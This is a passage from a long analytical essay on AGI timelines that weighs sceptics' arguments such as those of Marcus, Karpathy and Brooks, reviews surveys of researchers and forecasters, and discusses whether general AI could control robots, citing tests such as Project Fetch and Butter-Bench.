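LeCun's broader argument is harder to dismiss, but it may not be about AGI as most researchers define it. He could be right about household robots while a system based on LLMs automates programming, law and AI research. His argument rules this out only if such work also requires a kind of world model that LLMs lack. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against that requirement, because the agent has to find out what its actions do in an unfamiliar game and then plan. LeCun could fairly reply that a simple game is much easier to predict than a factory or a roomful of people.

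### Generalisation and the 50% bar

Marcus thinks neural networks generalise unreliably beyond the examples they learned from. In the 1990s he illustrated this by training a small network to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0. When he gave it a number ending in 1, it still ended its copy in 0. A person would have understood that the task was to copy, but nothing in the training had shown the network what to do with a final 1. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness on a vastly larger scale. They seem general because their training covers so much, but they fail, sometimes absurdly, on cases it doesn't cover.

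Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Today's AI agents partly do this by writing and running programs, so he can claim some credit for their success. But an LLM decides which program to write, and he thought LLMs would handle that kind of open-ended decision badly.

The 2026 results weaken his argument but don't refute it. If LLMs can only handle cases close to their training data, it's hard to explain how Astra did so well at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But the games are tidy, and LLMs' success may depend on tidiness rather than familiarity. Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean tests and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He says the best attempts to measure it are odd experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and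 government paperwork.

Marcus also objects that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to dependable work, because the headline figure requires only a 50% success rate. The objection is strong. On METR's curve, with β at 1, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes (16 hours divided by 99). This is an extrapolation, since METR hasn't measured reliability that high, but it shows why a company impressed by the 16-hour figure might still not trust the model with its payroll.

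A 50% success rate can be very useful when results are quick to check. If a programming task has a reliable test, a model that makes five independent attempts at that rate has about a 97% chance of passing at least once. The attempts may not be independent, though, because a model that misreads the task once will often do so again. And some work, such as medical or hiring decisions, may have no quick test. Marcus's objection therefore applies to much of the work people do, but it is weaker for AI research, which involves a good deal of code that researchers can test.

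Marcus has also made his scepticism testable. In 2024 he and Brundage turned their ten criteria into a bet, which Brundage wins if AI can meet eight of them by the end of 2027.

### Karpathy's decade, and his change of mind

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on driver assistance. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He wanted an AI agent to be like an employee or intern someone would hire (Willison, 2025), and by that standard the agents of the time were not good enough. They lacked intelligence and context, and couldn't retain what people told them.

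This last gap is a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A new employee who files an expense claim wrongly in the first week usually gets it right by the third month. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after release, so it will keep making the same mistake unless someone writes down the correction and supplies it each time.

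Karpathy's ten-year estimate is an intuition he formed after watching about 15 years of predictions and how they turned out. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He also had a more definite reason, from his time at Tesla. Ojha, in *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, explains Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each step from 90% reliability to 99%, then 99.9% and so on, takes about the same amount of work. If each step takes a team two years, going from 90% to 99.999% will take eight, so a spectacular demonstration can come very early in the process.

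Karpathy changed his mind about agents within months. In October 2025 he called their code "slop" and said autocomplete was his "sweet spot". *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that by late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he thought agents barely worked before that December and had been reliable since. His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

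In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on speeding up the training of its models with Claude. By October, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he was writing that AI could do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years. But he added that most professionals still saw only "a modest uplift", while a small group were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

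None of this means Karpathy has withdrawn his ten-year estimate, which was about AGI rather than programming, and he now works for a company that sells agents. But he based the estimate on an intuition about how long such problems take to solve, and one of them took about ten weeks. People who still quote "a decade away" as his view should at least give its date.

### Performance, competence and deployment

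Brooks has made a version of his main argument since at least 2015, when he published *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. When a person performs a task well, others can infer a good deal about what else that person can do. For example, someone who can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee can probably say whether a frisbee is edible. People make the same inference about machines, but it is often wrong. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* adds that most successful AI products have a human somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence makes up for the machine's shortcomings, and that rare cases can take decades to find and fix.

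Waymo's driverless taxis are his best example. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections. A passenger who had taken fifty smooth rides would have had no reason to expect this.

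The same essay claims that LLMs "cannot reason at all". This was a bold claim in 2024 and is very hard to defend in 2026, now that Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Brooks insists that only human-style reasoning counts, but under that definition the claim no longer predicts what LLMs will fail to do. By January 2026 he was praising the "real progress" in coding assistants, though he described it as narrow.

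Brooks's argument about deployment is stronger. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* says people confuse the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to reorganise around it. Hardware takes longer. Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He thinks reshaping the world's economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale.

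This argument applies more to AGI's effects than to its arrival, since a system could meet most definitions of AGI years before the average firm used it. It also doesn't account for recursive self-improvement, because AI companies can use AI in their own research without persuading anyone else to reorganise. Anthropic says its agents can already delegate hours of work to other agents.

Unlike most commentators, Brooks publishes dated predictions and scores them every January. He made the first set on 1 January 2018 and plans to continue until 2050.

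| Prediction from 2018 | Date Brooks gave | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | He counts LLMs, from 2023 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco about eight years early, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aimed for ten cities by the end of 2026 |
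| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demonstration from 2023, in use in 2025 | Conversation achieved, long-term memory not |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is fair for cars, robots and space travel, but he scores himself generously in two ways. Most of his forecasts say "not before" some year, which can fail only if the event comes early, so a pessimist who picks late dates will rarely be wrong. He also credits himself with predicting something beyond deep learning and counts LLMs as that thing, although his own account of how they work makes clear that they are deep learning. He admits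 that he had no idea LLMs would be the breakthrough.

### The gaps that the AAAI panel named

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 researchers, including Brooks. AAAI (2025) lists abilities that AI would still need for AGI, including long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning. Besides sceptics, its contributors on AGI included Bengio, who is worried about fast progress, and Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

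The objection has weakened most on long-term planning. In the year after the report came out, the longest time horizon that METR measured grew at least sixteenfold. To finish a 16-hour software task, a model has to keep track of a plan and revise it. The objection still applies to planning without a clear specification, since OpenAI's agents do very little high-level planning and METR found models weak at judgement.

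Continual learning remains a serious gap. Frontier models can learn a surprising amount within one session, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but what they learn mostly stays in the text in front of them and doesn't change their weights. Developers get around this by releasing new models every few months and by letting agents keep notes. Neither is much like the way a nurse gets better at the job by working on one ward. Researchers are trying to close the gap with designs such as Google's Titans, which *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (Jung, 2026) cites as an example of a model that could update its knowledge as it runs.

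Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as what a client said on Tuesday and what happened next. The workaround is better here, because an agent can store and search a record of every conversation. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that records can help a lot. But an agent can search a record of events without having learned from them. In January 2026 Brooks still thought that a coherent conversational agent would need some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating of the model too.

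Causal reasoning is harder to score. People who carry umbrellas are more likely to have wet shoes, but handing out umbrellas wouldn't wet anyone's shoes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the chance of wet shoes given an umbrella, P(wet | umbrella), differs from the chance if someone intervenes to provide one, P(wet | do(umbrella)). AAAI argues that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns the first kind. An agent with a body can act, see what happens and correct its causal model.

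The report grants that a body isn't strictly necessary for this. A coding agent, for example, can now carry out a small experiment by changing one line, running the program and checking whether the bug has gone. So the objection has weakened for software, and for games that an agent can explore. It is much stronger for medicine or economics, where a model can't run most of the experiments and a correct causal answer may only repeat what somebody wrote.

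AAAI also complained that LLMs' reasoning was merely plausible, with no guarantee of correctness. Computer-checked proofs partly solve this problem in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The model can still make mistakes. The checker will catch a faulty step in a formal proof, but there is no comparable way to check a business plan.

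Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the report as a rejection of the industry's methods. The report's chapter on embodied AI is more hopeful than that headline, stating that there are so far "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform at or above human level.

### How past predictions have fared

AI optimists have a long record of being wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Brooks tracks twenty predictions about self-driving cars, made around 2017 and mostly by executives. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his reckoning none had come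 true.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared 2025 the "year of agents". Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that this was at least premature.

The sceptics' failed forecasts are more recent and were proved wrong sooner. In January 2022 LeCun said that no LLM, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. His forecast about what LLMs could learn was wrong, though he can still say that describing a push isn't the same as being able to predict one from video. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, Marcus published an essay arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall.

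These failed predictions are famous ones, so they don't show how often either side is wrong. The optimists were mostly wrong about when machines would do whole jobs in the world, while the sceptics were mostly wrong about what a model would be unable to do on a screen. If that pattern holds, AI will keep passing tests sooner than sceptics expect and replacing whole occupations later than optimists expect. It might not hold. Brooks warned in 2017 that exponential trends can collapse when they hit a physical limit or no longer make economic sense, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) recounts. AI that speeds up its own development could instead make progress faster than the pattern suggests.

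The two sides have also moved closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast from late November (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at Epoch AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes him a sceptic by the field's standards. Yet he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either figure justifies serious planning.

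Their forecasts for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

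## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

Amodei, LeCun and the others quoted so far are prominent partly because their views are strong. Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary researchers think, but their estimates of when AI will have a 50% chance of matching people range from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, and some from how each organisation worded its question and whom it asked.

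### Whether current methods are enough

The survey result that sceptics quote most often comes from AAAI's March 2025 report. AAAI surveyed its wider community for the report and received 475 responses. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. AAAI found that 67% of its respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and that about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, with just over 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from fewer than 475 people.

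The respondents who answered questions on embodied AI favoured it, as one would expect of people who chose the topic. Three-quarters agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But only 20% thought research on embodied AI had to use robots, while 52% considered robots useful but not necessary.

The 76% figure does not show when researchers expect AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more big idea may also expect somebody to have it within three years, and a recent poll suggests that this combination is fairly common. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. It also reports that 66% thought AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or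 in three to five years (19.4%). These two groups add up to 118.4%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have held both views.

The poll is too small for us to infer much about researchers in general. About 6% of respondents said superintelligence already exists, so some probably read the definitions loosely.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has run the same survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The survey received 2,052 responses (10%), and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

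Respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042. Other respondents, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave that a 50% chance only by 2098. The figures for the two earlier rounds in this table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Round | People analysed | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
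|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and hardly changed by 2022, but it became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. But AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

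Estimates in the 2040s aren't new either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But it used that term for something easier, a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting events, also gave 80%, with a median year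 of 2047. These AGI dates cover only non-physical work, and the institute asked about robotics in a separate wave.

People often quote 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives this century, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falling before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published points. These estimates are rough, because multiplying the medians of two answers doesn't give exactly what the median expert would have said.

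The institute also asked the experts to predict when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first met the definition. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected an earlier report in which it had misinterpreted answers to a similar question. Experts had estimated that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario.

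Forecasters on Metaculus, a site open to anyone, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026 they expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second.

| Forecast | Does physical work count? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Yes, one assembly task | October 2032 |
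| AI Impacts, HLMI | Yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100; about 2057 without that condition |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Yes | 2098 |

Physical work is not the main reason the forecasts differ. The institute's experts gave a later date for AGI that works only on a computer than AI Impacts' researchers gave for machines that can do everything, including physical work such as roofing. Anything that met the HLMI definition would presumably meet the institute's too, so the difference must come mostly from who answered and how each organisation asked. Metaculus's dates are easier to explain, because a system could pass the site's fixed list of tests without being able to replace a single professional.

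### The 56-year gap

The strangest result is that AI Impacts' date for full automation is more than half a century later than its date for HLMI. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly split participants between the HLMI question and the full-automation question, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so individual researchers weren't contradicting themselves. Because the split was random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions about AI. Nearly all the gap must therefore come from the questions themselves or their context.

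*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* identifies two differences between the HLMI and full-automation questions besides their definitions. First, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, because people would have to think such a disruption quite likely for it to delay their answer by decades. Second, the full-automation group began by estimating when machines could do particular jobs, such as AI researcher.

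These questions about particular jobs may matter more. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons can easily think of other work that looks very hard to automate, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular work to mind. "Occupation" may also make people think about laws, unions and nervous customers, even though AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't test them because it changed the wording and the earlier questions together.

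The way AI Impacts combines answers makes the gap in dates look bigger. It fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, which produces a curve that climbs slowly. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions from 2023 and finds a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. At that rate, about 1.1 percentage points a year, a group that is 10 points less confident than another would give a date about nine years later. A 56-year gap would still require a very large difference in confidence.

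According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey still don't know why the gap is so large, although they think the definitions and framing contribute. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the 2023 round under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The 20% and 80% dates are a fairer summary than either median because nothing in the data shows which question got the better answer, and quoting 2042 without 2098 leaves out half the result.

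### Who answers, and when

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia answered at 84% of it, and this group expected HLMI earlier than others did, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

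The more serious problem is that frontier AI companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. AI Impacts thinks staff at these companies are probably under-represented as a result. This could matter a good deal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth.

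Surveying more staff at frontier companies would therefore probably produce earlier dates, but not necessarily more accurate ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may already over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can do. Company staff see unreleased models, which should help them predict, but they also own shares and have built their careers on the expectation that AI will work.

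The answers to AI Impacts' survey may also be out of date. Respondents replied two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. By the time the results came out, the longest horizon METR had measured was at least 16 hours. Many respondents would presumably answer differently now, but nobody can tell by how much until AI Impacts repeats the survey.

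The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had more recent information but still seems to have been too cautious about the near future. In the same wave, the institute asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

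The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes only about 1.4 doublings. Even at one doubling every 196 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the whole period since 2019, that would take about nine months and put the eight-hour horizon in early 2027. Unless progress on these tasks slows sharply, the experts' date will be about three years too late. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is closer to the trend. This is a reason to suspect that the panel leans towards late dates, though it doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because software tasks are the kind of work AI is best at.

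### AI Impacts' estimates of catastrophic risk

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Some researchers received slightly different versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

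The question behind these figures covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two, so the figures do not mean that researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying. The question also doesn't mention robots, so the figures can't show whether researchers think AI would need a body to endanger people.

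Critics have suggested that researchers who are worried about AI are more likely to take part in surveys about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by not mentioning risk in its invitation, and its 2023 data gives good evidence that it succeeded. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. However, this also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject before, which gives less reason to trust them.

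Self-selection can greatly skew a survey that doesn't guard against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports asking nearly the same question of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who are already worried about AI go to events about AI risk.

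A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still worry more about something else. Portfolio cites a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in answer to an open-ended question. Among AI Impacts' own respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI might help people spread false information such as deepfakes, and 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Asked about the next five years, 34% of them preferred faster global AI progress, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace.

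### Disagreement and uncertainty

A median date doesn't show whether forecasters disagree with one another or are each unsure. Suppose half of a group is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 and the other half is sure it will arrive in 2085. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance by 2035. A second group, in which every member thinks the two years equally likely, would produce the same average. AI Impacts' averaged curves combine disagreement with individual uncertainty, so a slow climb from 2048 to 2103 could come from either.

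The Forecasting Research Institute's range of 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is about when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives this century. The range leaves out the 20% chance that it won't, and it doesn't show how much the experts disagree with one another.

Some survey results show disagreement more clearly than others. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. These answers would still conflict if both groups were less certain. Risk estimates also vary widely. Nearly half of AI Impacts' respondents gave estimates below 10%, while about a quarter gave estimates of 25% or more, and the high answers pull the mean well above the median.

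Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the 2025 predictions of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because much of their disagreement is about what those scores will lead to.

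## Whether general intelligence in software could run a robot

An AI model on a server can already read a robot's cameras and send it commands. If general intelligence is most of what robots lack, an embodied AGI could follow soon after AGI in software. But robots may mainly lack good hands, or experience that nobody has recorded, in which case AGI in software wouldn't be enough.

A person operating a robot by remote control has general intelligence but has to work through the robot's cameras and grippers. Better software could let an AI control the robot as well as that person does, but it couldn't directly close the gap between the remote operator and someone using their own hands, because that gap comes from the robot's body.

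### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, much like Brooks's. Human brains see and move so well that people don't notice the effort. People still find abstract reasoning hard, which makes it look more difficult than it is.

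For today's models, a lack of data may explain as much of the paradox. People have written trillions of words that a network can learn from, but almost nobody has recorded how hard they grip a wet glass. Collecting enough data could make the paradox disappear if data is the main problem, but it might not be enough if movement is intrinsically harder than reasoning. Both explanations can be true, since a harder skill may take more examples to learn.

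### How a vision-language-action model works

Many leading robot systems use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. In an example from Google DeepMind, someone asks a humanoid called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

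Often a slower planning model, a language model that also takes in images, first breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can. It passes these steps to the VLA, tracks progress through the cameras and decides when to move on or try again.

The VLA receives the current step in words, the latest images and the positions of the robot's joints. It converts these into lists of numbers, which one network processes together. Developers usually build a VLA from a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can recognise a watering can even if no robot has ever picked one up.

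The VLA then produces a short sequence of movements, often called an action chunk:

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(images, joint positions, instruction)

Here π is the network, H is the number of movements in the chunk, and each a is a list of target positions for the arms and fingers. At 50 movements a second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second. Predicting several movements together makes the motion smoother and gives the network time to predict the next chunk. But the robot will react late if the can slips halfway through, so many systems carry out only part of a chunk before taking new images and predicting again.

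Beneath the VLA, a fast controller turns the target positions into motor commands, typically hundreds of times a second. It compares where each joint is with where it should be and corrects the difference. On a humanoid, it also has to keep the robot upright. It can do all this without identifying the objects the robot handles, such as a watering can.

Using an AGI as a robot's planner might not help much yet. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) points out that robot companies use planners far smaller than the best language models. Figure's planner had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Small models respond faster, but the choice also suggests that the VLA, rather than the planner's reasoning, limits how well robots do jobs such as unloading a dishwasher.

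An AGI might instead control the movements itself, but it would have to be fast. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA announced in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, which delays every command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. DeepMind also makes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot.

### Training data and simulation

Developers train most VLAs to imitate people. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer records the images and movements. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, quotes a description of the usual method by Benjie Holson, who works with him at the robot company Robust.AI. An operator moves a second copy of the robot, or wears a headset and uses hand controllers, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between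 its movements and the operator's. In the simplest version, it minimises the average of

‖predicted movements − operator's movements‖²

Training a network to imitate recordings of a human operator works well while the robot stays close to what the operator did. But a small error can leave a towel, for example, in a position that never came up in the recordings, so the network has nothing to imitate. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors can build up. Recording people as they recover from mistakes helps, but takes more of their time.

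Robots have far less training data than language models. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the trillions of tokens in an LLM's training text with the largest robot datasets, which hold up to about a million episodes. An episode is a recording of one whole task, so it contains far more than a token does. Even so, a million episodes of 20 seconds each would last only about 5,600 hours, roughly a third of the time that LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. Private collections can be much larger. The startup Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of robot data.

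Video of people is far cheaper to collect. Brooks cites a report that Tesla was training its Optimus humanoid on recordings from workers wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. Figure also planned to teach its robots from first-person video. Such footage shows where a hand went, but not how hard it pressed or whether the object had started to slip.

Simulation avoids most of the cost, since thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. But simulated worlds differ from the real one, and if the simulator gets the friction of a plate slightly wrong, a network can learn a grip that never works in a real kitchen. Developers reduce this risk by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that the real kitchen resembles one more variation. The method has worked well for walking, but it is harder to apply to cloth, which can crumple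 in countless ways. Stanford University concludes that simulators remain useful but need extensive real-world data to stay accurate.

General AI models can speed up robotics without controlling a robot. DeepMind used its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn real camera scenes into thousands of simulated practice episodes for Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Argon also worked out from video why the robot had failed at a task, and helped researchers test improvements. An AGI would presumably speed up robotics more.

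### General models in control of robots

Anthropic has tested how well a general model can work with a robot it wasn't specially trained to use. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's best model, could not do the work alone and got stuck at the start, trying to connect to the dog.

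Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model's tasks included connecting to the dog's camera and laser distance sensor and writing a program to detect the ball. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361.

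Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the dog to fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring it back. People using handheld controllers had managed this with some practice, because they could see the ball going off course and correct their next nudge. A more experienced researcher later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and supporting software.

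The impressive times are for programming, which language models were already good at, and none of the tasks involved low-level control of the dog's legs. The results show that AI can quickly set up an unfamiliar robot, but they don't show that it can handle objects. Still, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics. The progress came from making the model better in general, as one would expect if an AGI could learn to use robots without years of special training.

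Butter-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, suggests the opposite. Sharrock and colleagues gave language models a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The model chose simple actions, such as driving forward, taking a photograph or going to a point on a map, and the robot's ordinary navigation software carried them out. The robot had no hands, so no failure could be due to a VLA controlling them badly. Each model tried each task five times. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

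| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages at the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into stages of up to four metres | 40% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |
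| Average | 40% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the six models. It succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, so their order means little. The gap between models and people, however, is far too large to be chance.

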